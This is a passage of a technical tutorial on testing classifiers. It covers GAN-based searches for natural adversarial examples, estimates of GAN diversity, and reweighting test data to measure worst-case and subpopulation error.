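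The discriminator doesn't reliably catch such changes either. An 8 is a realistic digit, so a discriminator that judges only realism has no basis for rejecting it. Xiao and colleagues try to prevent this by drawing the discriminator's real images from the original class. Yu and colleagues found that a perturbation of limited size could still "wipe out the important part of the generated image", and they added a loss from a discriminator that takes the intended label into account.

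Even as a measure of realism, the discriminator's score is limited. A good score shows only that one network, trained against one generator, could not distinguish the perturbed images from real ones, and people may notice differences that it missed. AdvGAN's generator also minimises a sum of losses, so a worse realism score can be offset by a more successful attack. When Xiao and colleagues asked people which image in a pair looked more realistic, the participants chose the perturbed one 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But those images were photographs with a pixel limit of 0.01, a thirtieth of the limit for the digits, and the researchers did not ask participants what the images showed.

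## Searching a trained generator for misclassified inputs

AdvGAN and its successors train a generator to fool a particular classifier. A tester can instead train a generator on ordinary data alone, freeze its parameters, and search its outputs for ones the classifier misclassifies. The search changes only the random vector $z$, so every candidate is an output the generator could also have produced by random sampling. If the generator is good, the candidates look like real data even when they aren't close, pixel by pixel, to any collected image.

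The simplest search feeds random vectors to the generator and keeps the outputs that the classifier mislabels. If the generator is faithful to the real data, these failures appear at about the classifier's base error rate, but the tester can't control which ones appear. In more elaborate searches, the tester looks near a particular real input, or starts from a chosen class and aims for a chosen wrong label.

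### The nearest output that changes the prediction

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) start from a real input and look for the closest generated input that the classifier labels differently. They measure closeness in the generator's latent space. Thickening one stroke of a digit changes many pixels, but it can be a short step in the latent space if the generator has learned how handwriting varies.

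A generator only turns vectors into data, so the search also needs a way to find the vector that corresponds to $x$. Zhao and colleagues first train a Wasserstein GAN on unlabelled data. They then train a second network, the inverter $I$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x \, \|G(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_z \big[\mathcal{L}(z, I(G(z)))\big] .$$

The first term is small when a real input survives the trip into the latent space and back. The second is small when the inverter recovers the random vector behind a generated input; $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch, and $\lambda$ is 1. The adversarial example is then $x^* = G(z^*)$, where

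$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \|\tilde{z} - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde{z})) \neq f(x) .$$

The search needs only the classifier's predicted labels:

1. Compute the starting vector $I(x)$.
2. Draw $N$ random vectors within a small distance of it, generate an input from each, and classify them all.
3. If no prediction changes, extend the distance by $\Delta r$ and draw again. Otherwise, return the nearest vector that changed the prediction.

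For images, Zhao and colleagues used $N = 5{,}000$ and $\Delta r = 0.01$, so a search that succeeds at a distance of 1.6 takes about 160 rounds and 800,000 queries. A second version starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, and was about four times faster. Even a quarter as many queries, about 200,000, would be too many for a service that caps them. In both versions, the distance found is an upper bound on the minimum, because random sampling can miss a nearer vector.

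### Results on digits, buildings and sentences

Zhao and colleagues compared classifiers by how far the search had to move. The last column gives the share of inputs for which the search had to move farthest for that classifier, among the classifiers tested on the same task.

| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy | Average latent distance | Longest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
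| MNIST digits | LeNet, a convolutional network | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |
| Textual entailment | Averaged word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| Textual entailment | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| Textual entailment | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

More accurate classifiers needed longer moves in latent space to reach a misclassified input, and the same relation held across 80 digit classifiers of varying size and training. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose using this distance to compare classifiers without labelled data. The comparison is valid only if every classifier is tested with the same generator and search procedure. A distance of 1.6 in one generator's latent space can't be compared with distances in another's, and a weak search makes any classifier look more robust.

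In textual entailment, the classifier takes two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so Zhao and colleagues searched continuous codes that a decoder turns into sentences. In one example, the first sentence describes a man grilling, and the second, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. Changing the second sentence to "The person is walking a dog" made the LSTM classify it as following from the first. For the TreeLSTM, the search produced "A man is winning a race", which the classifier labeled neutral. That label could be right if the racer is a different man.

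The method also works on systems that are not classifiers, as long as a program can test the output for a fault. Zhao and colleagues searched for English sentences with two verbs that the October 2017 version of Google Translate translated into German with only one. The translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" omitted the verb for eating.

The search's weak point is the label, because its prediction-change criterion doesn't use a true label. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people said that 88% of the examples made against the random forest looked handwritten, and 71% of those made against LeNet. They judged the method's changes more natural than FGSM's 78% of the time. They also judged which example was closer to the original, but nobody asked them which digit they saw. The examples against LeNet needed longer moves and looked handwritten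 less often, so the label is more in doubt for LeNet, the better classifier. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large moves can produce inputs that appear to belong to another class, and they report seeing this happen.

In their photographs of churches and towers, for example, the search changed a "church" prediction to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings and, in one case, turning a tree into a tower. That last picture does contain a tower, so the classifier may be right. The classifier's test accuracy was also only 71.3%, so it misclassified more than a quarter of ordinary photographs without any search.

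### Searching within a chosen class

Song and colleagues avoid the inverter by starting from a random vector $z$ and a requested label $y$. Their generator $g(z, y)$ comes from an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which adds a third network $c$ to the generator and discriminator. This auxiliary classifier, which is separate from the attacked classifier $f$, learns to predict the labels of real and generated images. Training rewards the generator when $c$ assigns its image the label $y$.

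Suppose the tester wants images of a 3 that $f$ reads as an 8. The source label is $y_s = 3$ and the target label is $y_t = 8$. The search draws a random vector $z^0$ and then adjusts $z$ to minimise $\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$, where

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(0, |z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon\big)$$

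$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s))$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ falls as the attacked classifier assigns a higher probability to the image being an 8. $\mathcal{L}_1$ keeps $z$ near its starting point. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, moving one of the $m$ coordinates by 0.08 adds nothing to this term, and moving it by 0.25 adds $0.15/m$. Because each search starts from a different $z^0$, this term also keeps the searches from all ending at the same image. $\mathcal{L}_2$ falls as the auxiliary classifier assigns a higher probability to the image still being a 3.

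The search follows the gradient of this sum for 100 to 500 steps. If the classifier still doesn't output the target, the search draws a new $z^0$ and starts again. The classifier therefore outputs the target for every image the search returns, and the success rates don't measure how many starting vectors failed. The published pseudocode reverses an assignment, so when an attack succeeds, it overwrites the image with the empty result, and the loop never ends if implemented as printed.

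An optional version adds a small perturbation to the generated image, giving $g(z, y_s) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)$, and optimises $\tau$ together with $z$. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. The search can then adjust individual pixels, as PGD does, as well as vary the generator's output. Replacing the generator with a lookup table of test images and fixing $z$ would leave only the perturbation to optimise, making the method almost the same as PGD.

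### How people labelled the images

Song and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label images. Each page showed a worker ten images, with a button for each label and an "N/A" button for images that looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. Five workers labelled each image, and Song and colleagues took the majority vote as its true label. On real MNIST digits, the vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time, so the procedure adds little error.

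The table gives the results against adversarially trained classifiers, with 100 images for each pair of source and target labels. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The CelebA classifier classifies photographs of celebrities as male or female.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD success | Search without noise | Search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from Madry and colleagues | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
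| SVHN, ResNet | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column measures how often an attack works, while the search columns measure how often images that already fool the classifier keep their label. Comparing 85.2% with 10.4% therefore doesn't show that one attack is eight times stronger than the other. The 85.2% does show that this well-defended classifier misreads thousands of digits that people read correctly.

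Song and colleagues also attacked two certified classifiers for MNIST. A certified classifier comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change its prediction on a particular image. The stronger classifier's certificate guarantees that any attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ can succeed on at most 5.8% of the digits. Workers gave the intended label to 88.8% of the generated images that fooled this classifier and 86.6% of those that fooled the other. Both certificates still hold, because they cover only the neighbourhood of existing images, and the generated images are new.

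Agreement with the intended label varied widely between digits, which the averages don't show. For images meant to be a 1, workers agreed with that label only 57.3% of the time when the attack targeted the stronger certified classifier, and 48.3% when it targeted the weaker one. Perhaps a 1 can vary less than other digits before it turns into something else. All five workers chose the same label for roughly half of the images, including about 55% of the faces. Under the vote, an image still counted as a full success when two of the five saw another digit.

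Workers could often tell that the images were artificial. When Song and colleagues paired each generated digit with a real one, workers picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time for one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Images made by PGD with a limit high enough to reach a similar success rate were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%.

The valid images transferred poorly to other classifiers. An undefended ResNet with 99.3% accuracy on ordinary digits classified 92.7% of the valid images correctly. With added noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, its accuracy fell to 73.8%. Noise lowered accuracy further on four of the five other classifiers. Much of the transfer therefore came from the noise rather than the generated shapes.

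### Retraining the generator so that it needs no search

A search has to run again for every image. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, move the work into training. They first train a class-conditional GAN on ordinary data, then copy its generator and retrain the copy, $G_{\text{attack}}$, against the attacked classifier. The retraining loss is $\alpha L_a + \beta L_d$. The first part, $L_a$, is the classifier's loss for the target label. The second keeps the copy close to the original generator:

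$$L_d = \mathbb{E}_z \, \|G_{\text{original}}(z, y) + \rho - G_{\text{attack}}(z, y)\|_2 ,$$

where $\rho$ is a small random noise. For the same vector and label, the two generators should make nearly the same picture, but the classifier should get the copy's version wrong. After retraining, almost any random vector gives an error, and the generator no longer needs the classifier.

The next table shows error rates for classifiers that had undergone adversarial training with an iterative attack. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey images of clothing.

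| Data and classifier | Base error rate | PGD | Search of Song and colleagues | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 0.9% | 5.9% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, model A | 10.5% | 30.2% | 82.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, convolutional network | 2.4% | 11.4% | 89.8% | 99.6% |

AT-GAN has no human label check, so its 91.4% is the share of outputs that the classifier does not give the intended label, whether or not people would see that label in them. The earlier 85.2% for the latent search on MNIST counts only images that people confirmed, so these figures can't be used to tell which method produces a higher share of valid adversarial examples.

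AT-GAN's clearest advantage is its speed. Wang and colleagues measured 0.2 seconds for 1,000 images, against 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for the latent search. As with AdvGAN, these times leave out training, and the retrained generator is trained to fool one particular classifier. Compared with the search, AT-GAN saves enough time to make up for an hour of retraining after at most about 24,000 images, but the search can use the same generator on the next classifier without retraining it.

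The evidence on diversity and drift is much weaker. Wang and colleagues mixed 5,000 test images with 5,000 adversarial ones and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar images close together. With AT-GAN the classes formed separate clusters, as they do for real data, while with other attacks the clusters were less distinct. This is some evidence that the images still resemble their intended class, but it doesn't show that they are varied, because a generator that made a single image per class would also produce separate clusters.

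Model A errs on 91.4% of the digits AT-GAN generates but only 0.9% of real ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of AT-GAN's images is "very close" to that of real data, but these error rates show that this can't be right for images taken together with their intended labels, since the two distributions can share at most about a tenth of their probability. Either the images are unusual in some way or many of the intended labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues' proof that the distributions converge applies as the distance between the original generator and its copy shrinks to zero. In that limit, the copy makes the same images as the original, and the classifier gets most of those right.

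### What the generator leaves out

A search can find only the misclassified inputs that the generator can produce. If the training data contained crossed sevens but the generator produces only plain ones, the search will miss any errors the classifier makes on crossed sevens. Inspecting a page of good-looking samples does not reveal what is missing.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a test based on the birthday paradox: among only 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday exceeds one half. More generally, if a generator produces $N$ different images with equal probability, a sample of about $\sqrt{N}$ images is likely to contain a duplicate. The test has four steps:

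1. Generate $s$ images.
2. Have a program flag the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are near-duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples, and find the $s$ at which duplicates appear at least half the time. The number of distinct images is then about $s^2$.

For two GANs trained on CelebA, samples of 400 faces were enough to find duplicates, which suggests that each GAN can produce about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. A third GAN, ALI, which learns an inverter together with its generator, required samples of 1,000, which suggests about one million distinct faces. For a class-conditional GAN trained on CIFAR-10, 50 images of cars or frogs were enough, which suggests 2,500 distinct images per class, compared with 6,000 real ones in the dataset. The duplicates did not closely match any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised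 the data. These GANs date from 2017 or earlier, so a tester should run the test on the generator in use.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the birthday theorem behind the estimate assumes that all outcomes are equally likely. If one image appears 10% of the time, a sample of 20 contains it twice or more with a probability of about 61%, even if the generator can also make millions of others. Arora and Zhang reply that such a concentration is a failure of the GAN. It is for someone sampling at random, but a gradient search can still reach the rare images, so a low estimate does not strictly limit what the search can find.

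Some papers report diversity as a multiple of the training set's size, which can mislead when the training sets differ in size. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) reports a diversity of 3 for its own model and 0.8 for an older GAN. But the new model was trained on 20,000 images and the older one on 200,000, so the new model can produce an estimated 60,000 distinct faces and the older one 160,000. These counts are only roughly comparable, because the new model makes larger images and its duplicates were identified by a face-recognition network.

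The GAN objective itself may be the cause. Arora and Zhang cite a theoretical result that a generator with only about $n \log n / \epsilon^2$ distinct images can almost fully fool a discriminator with $n$ parameters, where $\epsilon$ is the gap to the best possible score. In their experiments, diversity grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. Learning an inverter as well does not guarantee diversity. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a summary of this theory, reports a later theorem that a GAN with an encoder can also come close to its optimum with few distinct images.

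The birthday test is also useful on the misclassified images. If a sample of 30 usually contains a pair of near-duplicates, a collection of 10,000 has only around 900 distinct images, and these may still all be misclassified for the same reason.

### Poor inversion and a fooled auxiliary classifier

The method of Zhao and colleagues depends on $G(I(x))$ being a good copy of $x$. If the copy loses the crossbar of a seven, the search explores the neighbourhood of a different digit. If the classifier labels the copy differently from $x$, the condition $f(G(\tilde{z})) \neq f(x)$ already holds at distance zero, and an inversion error looks like extreme fragility in the classifier. A tester should therefore classify the copy before searching and discard inputs whose prediction has changed. Zhao and colleagues found that adjusting the inverter's vector further, with the generator fixed, improved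 their examples, but this doesn't help if the generator can't produce the input.

The auxiliary classifier $c$ learns from the same kind of images as the attacked classifier $f$ and may make the same mistakes. The search can lower $\mathcal{L}_2$ with any image that $c$ labels as a 3, even if people see no 3 in it. Song and colleagues hypothesise that the errors of $c$ and $f$ are relatively uncorrelated, but their MNIST experiments do not test this because they set $\lambda_2$ to zero. The labels on those digits therefore depended entirely on the generator and on staying near $z^0$. On SVHN and CelebA they gave $\mathcal{L}_2$ a weight of 100, but people still rejected 15.8% and 8.9% of the images, respectively, when no noise was added.

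Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the classifier to fail before the generator does. A generator turns a short vector into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. For linear functions with independent random weights, small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a few outputs, so the classifier should be less stable than the generator. But trained networks don't have independent random weights, and Song and colleagues call the assumptions strong. The argument also doesn't imply that about half the images meant to be a 1 would fail.

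### Are these just ordinary test errors?

The images of a class occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Researchers often picture this part as a thin curved surface, called the data manifold, and a latent search is meant to stay on it. Moving along the surface makes a letter bolder or more slanted, while moving off it produces images that the data source never would, such as grey speckle on a blank background.

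Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argue that failures on the manifold are generalisation errors, the same mistakes that a large enough test set would contain. They define an on-manifold adversarial example by two conditions: the classifier gets it wrong, and the original label $y$ is still the most probable one under the true distribution. To find such examples, they train an encoder and a decoder for each class. With $z$ the encoded image, they solve

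$$\max_{\zeta} \; \ell_f\big(\text{dec}(z + \zeta), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \leq \eta ,$$

which is PGD in the latent space, with $\eta = 0.3$.

To test a case where the manifold is known exactly, they built a dataset from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. For each ordinary PGD example, they looked for the nearest image this process could produce. It was almost always the original test image, so the perturbation had moved the image almost directly away from the manifold.

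Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew and the test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success of ordinary PGD hardly changed. The pattern was clear on the synthetic letters and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. It was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoders matched the data less well. On CelebA, on-manifold success also fell with test error, but most of the images were not very realistic. Zhao and colleagues used a different generator and search, and the relation between accuracy and latent distance across their 80 classifiers is consistent with these results.

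Stutz and colleagues' claim that "on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization" goes a little further than this evidence. Test error and a search concern the same kind of mistake, but test error measures how common mistakes are, while a search tests whether one can be found. If a classifier errs on one realistic image in a million, a test set of 10,000 images will miss the problem 99% of the time, yet a gradient search may find it in seconds. A search can therefore succeed on 90% of its attempts even when the classifier's error rate in use is very low.

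A tester who wants to know how often the classifier fails should therefore draw vectors at random instead of searching, have people label the images, and compare the error rate with the base error rate on real data. The search is better for finding out what the failures look like. The tester can then add more of those cases to the training data. Stutz and colleagues improved test accuracy by training with on-manifold examples. The gain was large on the synthetic letters and smaller where the manifold was harder to model. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, training on adversarially chosen rotations, shears and shifts recovered the gain without a generator.

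Robustness to changes within a pixel limit needs to be tested separately from accuracy and from robustness to generated inputs. Stutz and colleagues found that more training data made their classifiers more accurate but no more resistant to PGD. Song and colleagues found that adversarially trained and certified classifiers resisted small perturbations but misclassified newly generated digits.

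## Reweighting test data to raise the measured error

If a classifier already gets some test cases wrong, a tester can raise the measured error without any new inputs by giving those cases more weight. This takes one pass of the classifier over labelled data, whereas a latent search needs a generator and many queries to find new mistakes. It is harder to choose weights that reflect a situation the classifier could meet in use.

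### Deriving exponential weights

Suppose each of $n$ test examples has a score $s_i$ for how wrong the classifier is on it, such as 1 minus the probability it gives the correct label. The tester chooses weights $p_i$ that add up to 1 and wants a high weighted average $\sum_i p_i s_i$. With no restraint, the best choice puts all the weight on the highest-scoring example. The usual remedy is to charge for moving away from uniform weights, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the price:

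$$\max_{p} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i s_i - \frac{1}{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln(n p_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = 1 .$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from uniform weights. It is 0 when every $p_i$ is $1/n$ and $\ln n$ when one example has all the weight. A larger $w$ makes the divergence cheaper. The solution takes three steps:

1. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero: $s_i - \frac{1}{w}\big(\ln(n p_i) + 1\big) - \lambda = 0$.
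2. Solve for the weight: $p_i = \frac{1}{n} \exp(w s_i - w\lambda - 1)$.
3. Only $w s_i$ differs between examples, so the constraint fixes the rest:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(w s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(w s_j)} .$$

The objective is concave, so this is the only maximum. At $w = 5$, an example whose score is 0.1 higher than another's counts $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as much. Exponential weights also have a smaller KL divergence than any other weights with the same average score.

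Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, use the same formula with $r = 1/w$ to weight training examples. They note that the weights become uniform as $r$ grows without limit, and that a single example gets all the weight at $r = 0$.

### One hundred test cases

In a test set of 100 examples, the classifier is confident and right on 80, which each score 0.1, and less sure but still right on 12, which each score 0.4. It misclassifies the other 8, which each score 0.8. At $w = 5$, the total unnormalised weights of the three groups are $80e^{0.5} \approx 132$, $12e^{2} \approx 89$ and $8e^{4} \approx 437$. The misclassified examples account for $437/657$, or about 66%, of the total weight, which is the weighted error.

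| $w$ | Weighted error | Effective sample size | KL divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 93.9 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 24.2% | 71.8 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 17.5 | 1.14 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 8.0 | 2.52 |

The classifier makes the same eight mistakes in every row, so a report that gives only the 66% leaves out $w$ and the error at $w = 0$, which the reader needs most.

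The effective sample size, $(\sum_i p_i)^2 / \sum_i p_i^2$, drops to about 17.5 at $w = 5$ and to about 8 at $w = 20$, where almost all the weight is on the eight mistakes. If one mistake had scored higher than the rest, the effective sample size would have kept falling toward 1 as $w$ increased. The formula also somewhat overstates the test's reliability because it treats the weights as fixed in advance. Here the tester chose them after seeing the mistakes, which raises the weighted error and makes it noisier.

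### Two limits on how far the error can rise

A tester can keep the weights within bounds by requiring them to describe a subpopulation, a group that makes up at least a share $a$ of the data. Such a group can contain at most all the mistakes. If the classifier errs on a share $e$ of the whole, its error within the group is at most

$$\min(1, \, e/a) .$$

With $e = 8\%$ and $a = 20\%$, the limit is 40%. The worst 20 of the 100 examples are the 8 mistakes and the 12 uncertain cases, and 8 out of 20 is 40%. These 20 examples have an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.19 for all 100.

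Under this requirement, no example's weight can exceed $1/a$ times its uniform weight. In the table's row for $w = 5$, each mistake has 8.3 times its uniform weight, so the row can describe a group of at most about 12% of the data.

The limit can also be used to find a group size that guarantees a tolerable error. If the tester can tolerate an error of 20%, a classifier with an overall error of 8% is acceptable on every group that makes up at least 40% of the data, whoever belongs to it. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, call the smallest group size with acceptable worst-case loss a certificate of robustness. To make the certificate reliable, the tester has to allow for sampling error in the 8%.

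The other common limit caps the KL divergence. For a given total weight $q$ on the mistakes, the divergence is smallest when the mistakes share $q$ equally and the correct cases share the rest equally. The highest error under a cap $\rho$ is then the largest $q$ for which

$$q \ln\frac{q}{e} + (1 - q) \ln\frac{1 - q}{1 - e} \leq \rho .$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), reweighting can raise an error of 1% to about 8%, 5% to about 17.3%, and 8% to about 22.5%. Raising a 5% error to 100% requires $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats.

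A minimum group size is easier than a limit in nats to discuss with the people who will use the classifier. Few of them could say whether 0.1 nats is a large change in a hospital's mix of patients, but they may know that no group they care about is smaller than 5% of the total.

### Why freely chosen weights make most classifiers look bad

If the weights are unrestricted, a classifier that errs on one test image in 10,000 has the same worst-case error, 100%, as one that errs on half of them. The worst-case error then shows only whether a classifier makes any mistakes on the test set, and a single mistake could be due to a wrong label.

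Limiting the size of the reweighting keeps the error from always reaching 100%, but the worst-case error still adds little information beyond the ordinary error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for 0-1 loss, which counts every mistake as 1 and every correct answer as 0. They considered worst-case weights under a cap on an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. If one classifier has a lower ordinary error than another, it also has a lower worst-case error, as long as its own worst-case error is below 100%. If a classifier's worst-case error is 100%, so is that of every classifier with an equal or higher ordinary error.

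This is because both limits above depend on the classifier only through $e$ and rise with $e$, so the worst-case figure is just the ordinary error on a different scale. Under a cap of 0.1 nats, classifiers with errors of 5% and 8% rise to 17.3% and 22.5%, so the first is still better. In groups of at least 4% of the data, both can reach 100%, so they tie.

The theorem requires that each classifier is evaluated under the weights that are worst for its own mistakes, and that a mistake counts the same however confident the classifier was. Exponential weights based on a graded score do not meet the second condition, so they can change the ranking. For example, in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) perturbed every test image with PGD and then weighted image $i$ in proportion to $\exp(-\alpha m_i)$, where the margin $m_i$ is the probability of the correct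 label minus the highest probability of any wrong label. They interpret the weight as the chance that an attacker who knows the classifier will pick that image.

| Classifier and data | Equal weights | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.38% | 33.36% | 25.92% | 19.78% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 95.59% | 83.18% | 70.07% | 52.15% |
| MNIST, TRADES with weighted training | 95.20% | 86.34% | 78.10% | 66.71% |

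The table gives accuracies. TRADES is a form of adversarial training. Accuracy falls from 53.38% to 19.78%, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to "stronger adversarial examples", but the perturbed images are the same in every column and only the weights change. When they also recomputed the perturbations with the weights in the loss, accuracy at $\alpha = 2$ fell another 2.6 points, to 17.14%. Their printed formula for weighted accuracy divides by the number of test images, although the weights already add up to 1. The division should be removed, because with it no accuracy on 10,000 images could exceed 0.01%.

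On MNIST, TRADES has higher accuracy under equal weights but lower accuracy under all three weighted tests. This may reflect a real difference, but a change in confidence could produce the same reversal. Halving all of a classifier's margins would leave its predictions unchanged, but its result at $\alpha = 2$ would then equal its original result at $\alpha = 1$. For TRADES on MNIST, this would raise the result at $\alpha = 2$ from 52.15% to 83.18% without correcting any mistakes. A tester who compares classifiers under exponential weights should therefore first put their confidence on a common scale, or use a 0-1 score and accept that the ranking won't change.

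### AdaBoost and the size of the shift

AdaBoost, a training method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, builds a series of classifiers and reweights the data after each one. Its reweighting step shows how little a high weighted error can mean. If the examples that the latest classifier gets wrong carry a share $\varepsilon$ of the total weight, AdaBoost multiplies their weights by $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, divides the weights of the correctly classified examples by the same factor, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

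With ten equally weighted examples and two mistakes, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the factor is $\sqrt{0.8/0.2} = 2$.

| Examples | Weight before | After multiplying | After rescaling | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mistakes | 0.1 each | 0.2 each | 0.25 each | 0.5 |
| 8 correct | 0.1 each | 0.05 each | 0.0625 each | 0.5 |

The classifier now errs on exactly half the weight. The same happens for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, because the misclassified and correctly classified examples each have a total weight of $\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$ before rescaling. AdaBoost does this so that the next classifier can't succeed by repeating the last one's answers. The new weights are also exponential weights, with a score of 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer and $w = \ln\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, which is 1.39 here.

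A 50% error on AdaBoost's weights therefore doesn't indicate how good the classifier is. The weights do have to move further for a more accurate classifier, with a distance of 0.22 nats to raise the error from 20% to 50% and 1.61 nats to raise it from 1% to 50%.

Several researchers suggest reporting the smallest shift that pushes a system's average loss above a chosen threshold. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) calls this distance the system's stability and argues that people can judge how much loss they will accept more easily than how far the data may drift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) agrees. But the result by Hu and colleagues limits the benefit, because with free weights and 0-1 loss the distance also depends only on $e$ and adds no information beyond the ordinary error. It becomes more informative with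 graded losses or restrictions on the weights.

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) measures the smallest combined change to test inputs and their weights that raises the loss to a preset level. In one experiment, an adversarially trained network was the most stable when the changes were mainly to inputs, but a network trained with tilted losses, which give hard examples exponentially more influence, was the most stable when they were mainly to weights. A classifier's resistance to perturbed inputs therefore does not reliably predict how well it will handle a different mix of ordinary cases.

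### Weights tied to named groups

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to letting each example have its own weight. To fix it, they sort the data into groups, such as by class label or by where the data were collected, and give every example in a group the same weight. Reweighting can then change each group's share of the data but not the mix of examples within a group.

For one member of the f-divergence family, the Pearson divergence, and a moderate cap $\delta$, the worst-case error then has a simple form:

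$$R + \sqrt{\delta} \, \sqrt{\sum_z p(z) \, (R_z - R)^2} ,$$

where $R$ is the ordinary error, $R_z$ the error in group $z$ and $p(z)$ the group's share of the data. Take two classifiers that both err 8% of the time on data made up of two equal groups. One errs on 8% of each group, and the other on 2% of one and 14% of the other. With $\delta = 0.5$, the worst-case error is 8% for the even classifier and about 12.2% for the uneven one. Free weights would have rated them the same.

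Hu and colleagues measured both kinds of error for linear classifiers on held-out data, with the class labels as groups and a KL cap of 0.5 nats. The last column below applies the earlier KL limit to their ordinary errors, to show how high free weights could have raised the error under the same cap.

| Dataset | Ordinary error | Worst case, class weights | Worst case, free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
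| Phishing | 6.1% | 7.6% | about 41% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 14.4% | about 49% |
| Adult | 15.3% | 30.4% | about 59% |
| Blood | 22.4% | 62.3% | about 69% |

Class weights hardly raise the error on the phishing data, where the classifier is about equally good on each class. On the blood data, they raise it nearly as much as free weights do, so the classifier's errors must lie mostly in one class. Class weights can also change which classifier is best. On Adult, a classifier trained to withstand such shifts had a higher ordinary error (18.7%) but a worst-case error of 19.1% instead of 30.4%.

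Adversarially trained classifiers can be just as uneven across classes. Sow and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 result in which the classifier correctly labels 49% of attacked images on average, but only 14% in the weakest class. An attacker who uses only images from that class raises the success rate from 51% to 86% with the same perturbations.

### Weights tied to attributes

Named groups have to be few and known in advance, but the people a classifier serves worst may share a combination of attributes, such as an age range and a medical history. Li and colleagues therefore let the tester list attributes $Z$ and search over every subpopulation those attributes can define. If $\mu(Z)$ is the average loss of examples with attributes $Z$, the worst-case loss for groups that make up a fraction $a$ of the data is the average of $\mu(Z)$ over the fraction $a$ where it is highest. In finance, this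 is called the conditional value at risk.

Nobody observes $\mu(Z)$ directly, since each example supplies only its own loss. The procedure has two stages:

1. On one part of the test data, train a model to predict the classifier's loss from the attributes.
2. On the rest, select the fraction $a$ with the highest predicted loss. Average the predictions over this group and correct the result with the actual losses of its members.

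Mistakes now raise the worst-case loss above the average only if the attributes help to predict them. If the mistakes are scattered at random, the predicted loss is about the same for every example, and the worst case is close to the average. The test's severity depends on which attributes $Z$ includes. If $Z$ includes the whole input and its label, almost any set of examples can form a group, and the weights are again free. If $Z$ leaves out the attribute that predicts the mistakes, the test will miss the problem.

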